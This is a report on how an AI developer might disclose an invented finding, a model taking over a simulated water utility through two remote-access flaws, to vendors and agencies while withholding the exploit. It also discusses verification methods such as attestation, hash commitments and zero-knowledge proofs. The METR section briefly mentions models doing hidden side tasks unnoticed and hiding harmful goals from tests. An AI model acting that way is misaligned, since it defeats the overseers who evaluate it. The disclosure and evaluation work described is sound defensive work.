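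Leaks are a risk. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two from one week in October. Details of one flaw appeared on a public forum a day early, and reports of a batch of Linux kernel flaws went to a public mailing list instead of a private one. According to the security company Akamai, a researcher published a reconstruction of the first flaw before a patch existed, and people tried to exploit it before most administrators knew they had anything to patch.

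Security researchers often mark such reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for who may see them. TLP:RED limits a report to named recipients, while TLP:AMBER lets an organisation share it with staff and clients who need it. The labels have no legal force. They also restrict only who sees a report, so an agency could keep a TLP:RED report confidential and still build an attack from it.

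### The two flaws in the invented finding

In the invented water utility test, all six successes relied on two flaws in one company's remote-access product. The developer could divide the material like this:

| Recipient | Its part in the repair | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the remote-access product | Fixes both flaws | The affected versions, the location of each flaw and a minimal demonstration of each |
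| Monitoring teams at utilities | Detect attacks until the fix is in place | The traces that all six successful attempts left after the break-in |
| Water utilities | Restrict remote access, then install the fix | Instructions |
| The developer's own safeguards staff | Train the model to refuse such tasks and block attempts | Everything, including the prompts and the harness |
| Security agency | Makes sure that somebody is doing the repair | A notice, along with the redacted report |

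The vendor doesn't need the harness or the program that combines the two flaws into an attack. The developer can report each flaw separately, so that a leaked report reveals only one of the two flaws an attacker needs. The developer should still tell the vendor that the flaws work together, because the vendor might otherwise take months to fix a flaw that looks minor on its own.

The notice to the agency can be short:

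> On 3 March we sent a software vendor full reports on the two flaws that our model used in all six successful attempts. The vendor reproduced both by 9 March. Together, the flaws let an attacker take control of a utility, so we rate them as critical. We asked for a fix by 1 June, 90 days after our reports. No one else outside our company has the reports. We will tell you when the vendor releases the fix, or if it misses the date.

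This invented notice leaves out the vendor's name, which would help an agency with an offensive role find the flaws. A civilian agency may need the name to press a slow vendor or confirm that the reports exist. As with a tear line, it could ask for the name and explain how it would use it. The developer can't be sure that the agency will keep the name to itself, but a name reveals far less than an exploit.

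The rule doesn't settle what to do with the harness, because no vendor can repair it. Other AI companies might reasonably want to know whether it works with their models. If those companies allow it, the developer could test their models itself and send each company its own result.

### Project Zero's public notices

Project Zero has long given vendors 90 days to fix the flaws it reports. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline, although a vendor that commits to a fix within another two weeks can get an extension. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

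When the team let vendors set the timing, many fixes took more than six months and some never came, so it adopted deadlines. Of 2,131 flaws as of July 2025, it had published details of only 95 without a patch being available.

On 29 July 2025, Tim Willis announced a trial in which Project Zero would also tell the public about each report within about a week of sending it. The notice names the vendor or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days end. Project Zero holds back the technical details, any demonstration code and anything else it believes would materially help someone find the flaw.

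The trial is meant to help companies that build other people's software into their own products. For instance, a chip maker may fix a flaw in its driver, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker adds the fix to an update and the owners install it. Willis called the first part of this delay the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that knows a report exists can ask the chip maker about it and prepare. Willis thought the notices wouldn't help attackers, since everyone already assumes that complex software contains flaws.

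In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, security writer Schneier (2025) liked the policy's extra pressure on vendors to patch quickly, but worried that a notice that doesn't say how severe a flaw is could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

Google Project Zero's tracker shows early results for 107 reports from 2026. As of 3 November, 57 were closed, 44 were open and within the deadline, and six were overdue. Google's own products accounted for 14 of the 107 reports but five of the six overdue ones. The oldest two, both about its Pixel phones, had been open for 231 days. Schneier's point about Google's incentives still stands, but the notices have embarrassed Google as well as its competitors.

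They haven't visibly made vendors faster. Project Zero had sent 46 of the reports at least 90 days earlier, and vendors fixed 37 of those flaws (80 per cent) within the deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85 per cent) within 90 days. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the mix of products has changed, so the trial may have had a small effect in either direction.

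The tracker has even less information about the upstream patch gap. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, it lists the date the first user's device was protected as "Unknown". For the other 11, that date matches the date of the fix. Most of these concern companies such as Microsoft and Oracle that send updates straight to their users, where the gap Willis described hardly arises. The tracker doesn't record whether attackers have used the notices, and his confidence on that point may become less justified as AI models make it cheaper to search a named product for flaws.

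A developer dealing with an agency can copy most of this practice: the early notice, the fixed deadline and the refusal to share details with third parties. It can address Schneier's worry about panic by stating how severe the flaws are, as the invented notice does.

Two parts of Project Zero's policy fit the water utility example less well. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws partly by arguing that this usually reveals only one link in a chain that an attacker would still have to complete, but the invented finding contains the whole chain. Also, 30 days may be too short for utilities to install the fix, so the developer could wait until most of them have done so.

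Naming the product in public would also be riskier. Suppose the developer announced that its model had taken over a simulated water utility through remote-access software, and the same week published a notice naming the vendor to which it had just reported two flaws. Readers would infer that the model had used that vendor's software. The developer should keep the product's name private while its public judgement mentions utilities. It could still publish a hash commitment, a short code computed from the report's secret text, and use it later to prove that it had written the report by that date. Anthropic has done this for flaws it hasn't yet described.

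### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

A developer may not know who is responsible for a fix, or may contact them and get no answer. The US government has set up a clearinghouse that could help. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, who take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to find and confirm flaws, stop organisations from duplicating one another's searches, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

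The order gives the NSA a smaller part in the clearinghouse than in the testing of AI models. The Treasury has to consult the NSA's director, the head of CISA and the National Cyber Director when it forms the clearinghouse.

The clearinghouse opened on 14 July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as the government participants. It doesn't mention the NSA, but that is only limited reassurance because the NSA is part of the Department of War.

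Accounts of who is in charge of Gold Eagle also differ slightly. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it inside the Treasury, with support from the other departments. In September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as managing it together. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that, at the launch, the administration hadn't said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

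Officials told reporters that Gold Eagle was already taking in and confirming flaws, and that engineers from industry and government were deciding which to fix first. But they were still building a system to pass the flaws on without leaks, according to The Record. The launch statement doesn't include the number of flaws received or repaired.

In August, CISA and the Treasury released Gold Eagle, a tool that checks AI-assisted vulnerability reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's criteria become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA uses to coordinate disclosure with vendors (*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, ExecutiveGov). Anyone can submit a report, and Gold Eagle concentrates on open-source software, whose often unpaid maintainers say AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Sorting reports and removing duplicates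 would help those maintainers. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Companies that share information with Gold Eagle may rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from some lawsuits and keeps what they share confidential. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Before submitting a report, a developer should check whether the act is in force and covers the report. The law firm Wiley Rein suggests that a contract could provide similar protection if the act does not apply.

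For the two invented flaws, the developer knows the vendor and the vendor has answered, so the developer has no reason to send Gold Eagle the technical details too. If the vendor had gone out of business, or the flaws were in an open-source component used in hundreds of products, the clearinghouse could reach more of the people doing repairs than the developer could. In that case, the developer should assume that the NSA might see the report. The NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ both keep some flaws secret for offensive use rather than have them fixed, according to IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*.

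### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

Gold Eagle deals with software flaws and has announced no procedure for handling a report that an AI model can take over a water utility. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed an office that would handle such reports. They based it loosely on how security researchers coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, and interviewed 66 experts while designing it.

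The scheme has three roles. Finders, who may be AI developers, contracted testers, independent researchers or government evaluators, discover a dangerous capability and report it to a coordinator. The coordinator decides which reports are serious and passes those to defenders, who act on them. Depending on the danger, the defenders may be government agencies, AI companies or private organisations such as companies that make DNA to order. A report about biological weapons might go to the Department of Health and Human Services, and one about a model escaping human control might go back to the model's developer.

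In one scenario, a company finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA repeats the evaluation, is alarmed and informs the National Security Council. The company tightens its security, and federal agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws across several industries. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

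In the scenario, an early report gives defenders a year's head start. The scenario assumes that they can find and fix most of the important flaws within that year, which would be hard for utilities with old equipment. The agencies that repair the flaws also receive an offensive tool. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to limit knowledge of a new capability to those who need it, but the scenario doesn't separate the capability from the method of eliciting it.

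Under the routing rule, the coordinator would need only the aggregate judgement, and perhaps the redacted report, to decide which agency should act. It could then put the finder in touch with whoever does the repair, and they could share the technical details directly. No central office would accumulate attack methods, so a leak there would expose much less. However, the coordinator couldn't check reports thoroughly itself and might pass on some false ones.

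O'Brien and colleagues prefer a government coordinator but think one outside government is possible. A developer worried about offensive use might favour a coordinator outside government. Gold Eagle already comes close to combining the two, since VINCE is a joint project with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, but federal departments manage the clearinghouse.

### The H5N1 papers

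Biologists have tried to give details only to selected readers, but their first major attempt failed because no system existed for sharing them that way. By 2011, two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

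The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. In December 2011, it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government said it was working on a secure way to give the full information to people with a legitimate need for it. *Science* made its cooperation depend heavily on a written plan for providing that access.

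With such a channel, laboratories that monitor bird flu could look for the same mutations in wild viruses, and vaccine researchers could test their products. Many of those laboratories were in countries with outbreaks, including Indonesia, the source of the strain the Dutch team used. The channel therefore had to serve foreign scientists quickly, not just a few Americans with security clearances.

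In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought researchers, journal editors and public health officials together in Geneva. They had to settle who would hold the details if two papers were redacted, who would qualify to read them and how recipients would keep them safe. The group concluded that nobody could set up a system for sharing the details fast enough, given the national and international rules involved, and that redaction wasn't workable for these papers. It preferred publishing them in full after a delay.

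Export law also made it harder to share the methods with only the people who needed them. Governments control the transfer of some technical information about dangerous pathogens, but generally exempt research that scientists publish openly. Once the authors removed the methods from a paper and sent them privately to chosen readers abroad, the exemption might no longer apply, and they could need a licence.

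The advisory board looked at revised versions of the papers in March 2012 and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The board no longer thought the information would immediately enable misuse, and had heard new evidence that the information could help disease monitoring. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

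The board's first recommendation followed the routing rule, but nobody was in place to do the routing. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the recipients and getting their agreement before it removes any technical detail. The hypothetical developer has an easier task than the virologists did, because it only has to reach one vendor, which it can identify in advance. The people who could fix the problem the virologists found were scattered across dozens of countries.

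### Microsoft's protein data

A group led by Microsoft researchers set up the channel before publishing. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether AI could get dangerous orders past that software. The group used openly available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs, which missed many of the variants.

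The team didn't make any of the proteins, so it doesn't know how many would have been harmful. It used computer models to estimate which variants were most likely to keep working. It shared the problem confidentially with the makers of the screening software, who needed the details to improve their programs, and helped them develop patches before publication. After the patches, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. They still missed the rest, so the team didn't release everything even once the patches existed.

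The published paper contains the general approach and the results. The team arranged access to the sensitive data and code through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation based in Geneva. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and experts review the request. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it would be if misused, from summaries to the software that produced the variants. Approved applicants sign a use agreement with confidentiality terms.

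Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author, said the arrangement also allows the restrictions to be loosened later and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work. These provisions address the questions that Casadevall and colleagues had raised about the botulinum paper. *Science* accepted the arrangement in place of its usual requirement for open data.

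The developer in the invented example could look for a similar independent body to hold its harness. Researchers who build defences might have good reason to study it, and an outside committee would be better placed than the developer to choose among them. But a committee can only check who is asking and why. A security agency that defends networks could apply in good faith, receive a copy and later pass it to colleagues who attack networks, and nobody outside the agency would find out. It would be safer for the independent body to keep the only shared copy of the harness, run it against a replica of the applicant's network, and send the applicant a list of weaknesses to repair.

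## Letting the agency check a claim without seeing the method

In the invented water utility example, the developer withholds the harness and the exploit, so the agency can't reproduce the result of 6 successes in 20 attempts. It could instead check the result through a statement from an independent reader, a demonstration on a network of its own, a hash commitment or a zero-knowledge proof.

### Attestation

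In an attestation, an independent party reads the withheld material and states whether it supports the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer include this statement in its own report.

METR has published several such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Some cover sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. For the first, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts and gathered more evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic had given in public.

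METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in more detail. Anthropic had removed five passages from the report. METR asked what kind of material they contained, whether the stated reasons for removing them were right, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in reading them, and whether any removal affected METR's disagreements with the report.

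Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as protecting public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

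Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions had a clearer effect. The company told METR that one experiment testing whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed used a flawed method and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments. Someone who had read only Anthropic's report couldn't have made either adjustment.

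METR dropped an objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. METR didn't publish the explanation, so readers have to trust its judgement that it was good enough. Any attestation requires this kind of trust, because it proves only that a named reviewer saw the material and reached an opinion. Its value depends on how competent and independent the reviewer is.

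Reviewers can disagree with the company that gives them access. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about the claim that the model couldn't have hidden harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. METR judged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its own conclusion.

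The terms of access can weaken a review. Companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could withdraw without any announcement until they approved the use of their non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a company with worse results dropped out.

A reviewer who holds attack methods is also a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Having the reviewer read the material on the developer's premises, without taking a copy, would be safer.

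An attestation for the water utility finding could read:

> The developer paid us a fixed fee that did not depend on our conclusion. We read the logs of all 40 attempts and the four passages removed from the report. The removed passages contain nothing that would weaken the conclusion. We chose two of the six successful attempts and replayed their commands on a fresh copy of the simulation, and both took control of the utility. We then ran the model five more times with the developer's harness, and it succeeded twice without human help. We do not know whether the developer ran earlier tests that it did not show us, and we did not assess whether the simulation resembles a real utility.

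The reviewer in this invented statement ran the model again because replaying the logged commands would test only whether the exploit works, and a human specialist could have written those commands. If the developer's success rate is right, five new attempts will probably produce at least one success, so this check needs fairly few runs.

The developer and the agency should agree on the reviewer in advance. The agency would have little reason to trust one that depends on the developer for most of its income.

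### Demonstration on the agency's own targets

The agency can build a practice network and have the developer run its model there, instead of relying on a reviewer. The agency chooses the software, the defences and what counts as success, so the developer can't design an easy test. The agency also keeps the results and the plans of the practice network, which may resemble a secret network.

If the invented claim is true and the agency's network is about as hard to attack as the developer's, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). At the developer's price of $400 each, they would cost $4,000. One success would prove that the system can attack a network its developer has never seen. Ten failures would be harder to interpret, because the developer might have exaggerated or the agency's network might be harder to attack.

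A demonstration can also reveal the exploit. Agencies record the traffic on their own networks, so if the model gets in through the two unreported flaws, the agency will have a recording of a working attack. The developer could ask the agency to delete the recording but couldn't verify that it had.

The developer can avoid this by waiting until the vendor has repaired the flaws and most utilities have installed the fix. The agency would then run the old version of the product on its practice network. If the agency can't wait, it can use software with other flaws that are already public and repaired. That would test whether the model and harness can attack a utility, but it wouldn't confirm the two flaws or the six original successes.

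The two sides also have to decide where to run the harness. If it stays on the developer's computers, the agency sees only the commands that reach its network, but it can't rule out that a person is typing them. If the harness runs on a sealed computer in the agency's building, nobody outside can help the model, but the agency physically holds the harness. An independent observer could sit with the developer's computers and confirm that nobody intervened. The agency would have to trust the observer only on that point.

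Keeping the results secret protects the agency's systems, but everyone else has to rely on hearsay, as happened in June 2026 when statements about Mythos and classified networks conflicted. Before the demonstration, the developer should ask for permission to publish at least the number of attempts, the number of successes and the last stage the model reached. Otherwise the agency could describe the result however it liked, and the developer couldn't correct it.

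### The nuclear classifier

Sometimes the agency holds the dangerous knowledge and the developer needs it. In August 2025, Anthropic described a classifier it had worked on with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The classifier is a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones.

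To build the classifier, Anthropic had to know what a worrying conversation looks like. The NNSA couldn't give it classified facts about weapons, so the agency supplied a list of warning signs written so that the company's staff were allowed to read it. Anthropic didn't want to give the government its customers' conversations, so early tests used artificial ones. The classifier sorted about 96 per cent of these correctly.

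Both sides thus kept their most sensitive material private and exchanged something derived from it. This made the test less realistic, since real users may phrase questions in ways the artificial conversations didn't include. Outsiders also can't judge whether the list of warning signs is complete.

In the water utility example, the agency could similarly describe a typical utility's defences to the developer without sharing the plans of any real one. The developer could then add those defences to its simulation and repeat the test.

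### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length. Changing one comma in the document produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same code, or to recover an unpredictable document from its code. So the developer can publish the code now and the document later, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the document hasn't changed.

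A hash doesn't hide a document that readers can guess. Suppose the developer shares the hash of the sentence "The flaws are in Product X, version 3.2." A reader who lists 500 remote-access products with 200 versions each has only 100,000 sentences to try. An ordinary computer could hash them all in about a second and find the one that matches.

The developer prevents this by adding a long random value to the document before hashing it. With H for the hash function, r for the random value and m for the document, the published code is:

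c = H(r, m)

If r is 256 bits long, it has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a reader who correctly guesses the sentence m still can't confirm the guess without r. The developer later publishes r and m together. If the developer loses r, it can never prove what it committed to.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a ledger of commitments for flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, the ledger contained 7,349 entries. By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of repairs for 629.

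Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the project's maintainer, its ledger entry shows only the hash and a date. After the report, Anthropic adds the discovery date, the status and assessments of the flaw's severity. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

Anthropic doesn't say how many entries it has opened in this way. Its lists of public security advisories include about 100 different findings, or a little over 1 per cent of the ledger. The number opened may be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. For nearly all the entries, outsiders still have only a code and nothing to compare it with.

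The ledger's dates are weaker evidence than they appear, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that a hash existed by the time someone independent saved a copy of it. To prove a date, a developer should send the hash to several recipients that day, including the agency. The ledger page also doesn't mention adding a random value before hashing, so it's unclear how well the hashes would resist attempts to guess the contents.

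Even a properly dated commitment shows only that the developer had the document at that time. The document could be wrong, and its hash doesn't show whether the reported flaw is real. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 6,009 (94 per cent), leaving 367 unconfirmed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this check, and acknowledges that these may include false alarms.

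Developers could also abuse commitments by making too many. A company could commit to one document saying its model can take over a utility and another saying it can't, then open whichever suits it later. Anthropic's ledger guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries visible, with their hashes and dates. An agency should ask how many commitments a developer has made about a finding, and expect an explanation for any the developer doesn't open.

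For the water utility finding, the most useful step would be for the developer to commit, before the test, to a plan that specifies 20 attempts with each harness, the limits on time and money, and what counts as control. The developer could then commit to the full report before sending the agency the redacted one. These commitments would give the agency some protection against a developer that changed the rules after seeing the results or rewrote the hidden appendices after hearing the agency's objections, but they would not be evidence that the model succeeded six times.

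### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof can provide evidence that a hidden result is correct. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers and prints 5. The proof convinces a reader that somebody ran the program correctly and got 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

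Google used such a proof in March 2026 for an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, electronic passports and most cryptocurrencies. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography using Shor's algorithm. No such computer exists, but governments and companies need to know how large it would have to be so that they can replace the vulnerable systems in time.

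The answer depends on the circuit, the sequence of operations the quantum computer would carry out. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* two circuits that need far fewer computing resources than earlier ones. They estimated that either circuit could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), roughly a twentieth of the previous estimate.

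Google's team had published its earlier attack circuits in full. It withheld the new ones because an adversary might use them, but it worried that people would dismiss unsupported figures as an attempt to frighten cryptocurrency owners. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that Google had engaged with the US government about sharing the research, but not whether officials saw the circuits.

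The proof covers only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. A quantum computer would repeat this step many times, and it accounts for most of the computation. The proof gives upper limits on logical qubits, which are error-corrected units made of many physical qubits, and on the operations that largely determine the running time.

| | Circuit with fewer qubits | Circuit with fewer expensive operations |
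|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits for one step | At most 1,175 | At most 1,425 |
| Expensive operations for one step (average) | At most 2.7 million | At most 2.1 million |
| All operations for one step | At most 17 million | At most 17 million |
| Sampled inputs with the correct answer | 9,024 of 9,024 | 9,024 of 9,024 |
| Logical qubits for the whole attack | About 1,190 | About 1,440 |
| Expensive operations for the whole attack | About 81 million | About 64 million |

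The last two rows follow from a published formula. The whole attack needs 28 of these steps, and each requires about 197,000 further resource-intensive operations to look up values in a table. For the first circuit, the total is (2,700,000 + 197,000) × 28, or about 81 million operations. The lookups also take 16 more qubits. Google rounded the totals up to 1,200 qubits and 90 million operations for the first circuit, and 1,450 qubits and 70 million operations for the second.

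To produce the proof, Google wrote a checking program and ran it inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that imitates a computer and generates a proof that the program ran correctly. The program took the secret circuit as its input and did four things:

1. It computed a hash of the circuit and published it, which committed Google to that circuit.
2. It derived 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself.
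3. It simulated the circuit on every input and checked the answers.
4. It counted the qubits and operations and confirmed that they were within the limits.

The circuit doesn't have to be perfect. If it gives wrong answers on 1 per cent of inputs, the whole attack fails at most about 1 per cent of the time. Google therefore wanted to show that the circuit was right on at least 99 per cent of inputs. A circuit that was wrong on exactly 1 per cent would pass one random test with probability 0.99, and all of them with probability:

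0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰

A bad circuit's chance of passing the test is about 4 in 10⁴⁰. The chance has to be very small because a cheat could make a trivial change to the circuit, get a new set of test inputs and try again. Even after 10²⁰ tries, the chance of passing would be about 4 in 10²⁰. The test is much weaker against rarer errors. A circuit that was wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs would pass about once in 8,300 tries, but errors that rare would hardly affect the attack.

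Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the wording of the proof reveals two general techniques behind the circuits, but both were already common in published work. The proof also can't stop other researchers from finding similar circuits.

The proof does not cover all of Google's claims. Google estimates that an attack would need 500,000 physical qubits and could take about nine minutes against a Bitcoin transaction. Both estimates depend on assumptions about future hardware, including an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for each operation. A reader who verifies the proof still has to judge these assumptions separately.

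### The forged proof

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of a circuit that appeared to be better than both of Google's. The circuit supposedly used 1,164 qubits and 8.3 million total operations, none of them resource-intensive. Google's original checking software accepted the proof, which was cryptographically indistinguishable from a proof of a real advance.

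The company had found faults in Google's checking program, not made a discovery in quantum computing. The program didn't check the secret input carefully enough, so it missed some resource-intensive operations when counting them and accepted circuits that broke the rules of quantum computing. The forged circuit actually used almost 6 million of these operations and couldn't have run on a quantum computer. Specialists would have doubted a count of zero, but the forger could have chosen a more believable number.

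The proof correctly showed that the program had accepted a secret input, but the program was checking the wrong thing. Google fixed the faults, and Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version of the paper on 15 April 2026. According to Trail of Bits, the forgery didn't affect Google's scientific claims.

The published hashes of Google's circuits also changed in the corrected version. Babbush and colleagues explained that the circuits were the same, but they now hashed the files directly instead of a processed version. Readers can still check the old hashes with the old software. Anyone who makes a commitment should state exactly which file they hashed, since an unexplained change would look as if they had swapped the file.

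Trail of Bits could find the faults only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions. It concluded that zero-knowledge proofs require people to trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. An agency that receives such a proof should therefore insist on seeing the checking program and have specialists try to break it before relying on the result. The program contains no secret, so the developer has little reason to refuse.

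Another weakness of Google's proof is that it relies on elliptic curves itself, so somebody with a large enough quantum computer could forge it. Babbush and colleagues pointed this out and noted that the proof remains sound as long as no such computer exists.

### Why few AI findings suit this kind of proof

Google's claim suited a zero-knowledge proof unusually well because adding two points on a curve has one correct answer, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. A program can't check in the same way whether a model's advice would help a novice make a dangerous chemical. Experts would have to grade the advice, and the proof could show only that somebody had entered their grades.

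Software exploits are a better fit, because a program can simulate a computer and check whether a secret input takes control of it. Researchers had proposed such proofs before Google's, but according to Babbush and colleagues, they seem to have been demonstrated only on flaws that were already public. For the water utility finding, the checking program would have to contain the remote-access product, so publishing the program would reveal the product's name. If the developer hid the product as well, the agency couldn't tell whether the exploit worked on real software or on something the developer had written to be easy to break.

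A proof that the exploit works also wouldn't show that the model wrote it. To show that, the developer would have to prove every step of the model's computation as well as the attack. Trail of Bits notes that these proofs take a lot of computation even for ordinary programs, because each step has to be proved. A large model performs vastly more steps than Google's simulator.

A developer could also inflate the success rate by choosing which runs to report. Google's team couldn't keep only the favourable test inputs, because its program chose them, but a developer could run its model 200 times, pick 20 runs that include six successes, and produce a valid proof for each of them. A commitment to the test plan would help, but only if somebody could confirm that the developer hadn't made other attempts.

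A proof cannot show that a test was realistic, because the checking program applies whatever definition of success its developers gave it. If the simulated utility has no alarms, staff or backup controls, even a perfect proof would show only that the model can take over a utility that lacks them. To judge whether the test was realistic, the agency has to compare the simulation with real utilities, or test the model on a network that the agency considers realistic.

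The developer in the invented example would therefore do better with the other three. It could commit to its test plan and full report, have an independent reviewer read the logs and rerun the model, and offer a demonstration once most utilities have installed the repair. An agency that only wants to warn utilities needn't wait for any of this. An official setting the model's risk class should have at least the reviewer's attestation, and preferably also a test on the agency's own network.

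| Way of checking | How it works | What it proves | What it leaves open | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | An independent reviewer reads the withheld material and states a judgement | A named reviewer saw the material and thinks it supports the claim, or doesn't | Whether the developer showed everything | The reviewer lacks skill or independence, or thieves steal the method from it |
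| Demonstration on the agency's targets | The developer's model attacks a network that the agency built | The system can succeed on a target its developer didn't choose | Whether it would succeed elsewhere, and why it failed if it did | The agency records the exploit, or a hidden person helps the model |
| Hash commitment | The developer publishes a code computed from a secret document and a random value | The developer had that exact document by the date an outsider received the code | Whether the document is true | Readers guess a predictable document, or the developer opens only convenient commitments |
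| Zero-knowledge proof | A published program checks a secret input and produces a proof of the result | The program accepted an input that the developer holds | Whether the test was realistic, and whether an AI model did the work | Faults in the checking program let a false claim through |

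## Testing whether the withheld method can be worked out

The developer in the invented water utility example can give the agency good evidence for its claim while keeping the harness and the exploit to itself. Whether this keeps the finding out of the agency's own attacks depends on two premises:

1. The agency can't use the finding in an attack without the method.
2. The agency can't get the method by other means.

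If both are true, withholding the method means the finding can be used only for defence. If only the second is false, withholding the method delays offensive use, and the developer must judge whether the delay is long enough to matter.

### Whether an attack needs the developer's method

The first premise is true of the attack itself, because knowing the model's success rate isn't enough to break into a water utility, but it is less true of the preparations. An offensive unit that read the redacted report would learn that the model is worth acquiring, that an ordinary harness failed, and that two engineers built a successful one in six weeks. It could immediately assign two of its own engineers to build another.

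The unit doesn't need the developer's method either, as long as it finds one that works. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the old and repaired versions of a program and asked them to attack the old one. In 17 of the 26 successful attacks, the repair led the agent to the flaw it used. In another seven, the repair only influenced the search, and in four of those the agent rejected the repaired flaw as too weak and found a different one. An agency that knows about the two flaws in the invented finding could likewise end up using another flaw, which no vendor is repairing.

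So the first premise holds only if "the method" means any method that works. This makes the second premise harder to defend, because the agency can get a working method by reasoning from published research, studying the vendor's repair, or experimenting with the model.

### How Google's withheld circuits came out

Google's withheld quantum circuits are the best-documented test of the second premise. An outsider published comparable circuits 63 days after Google released its zero-knowledge proof in March 2026.

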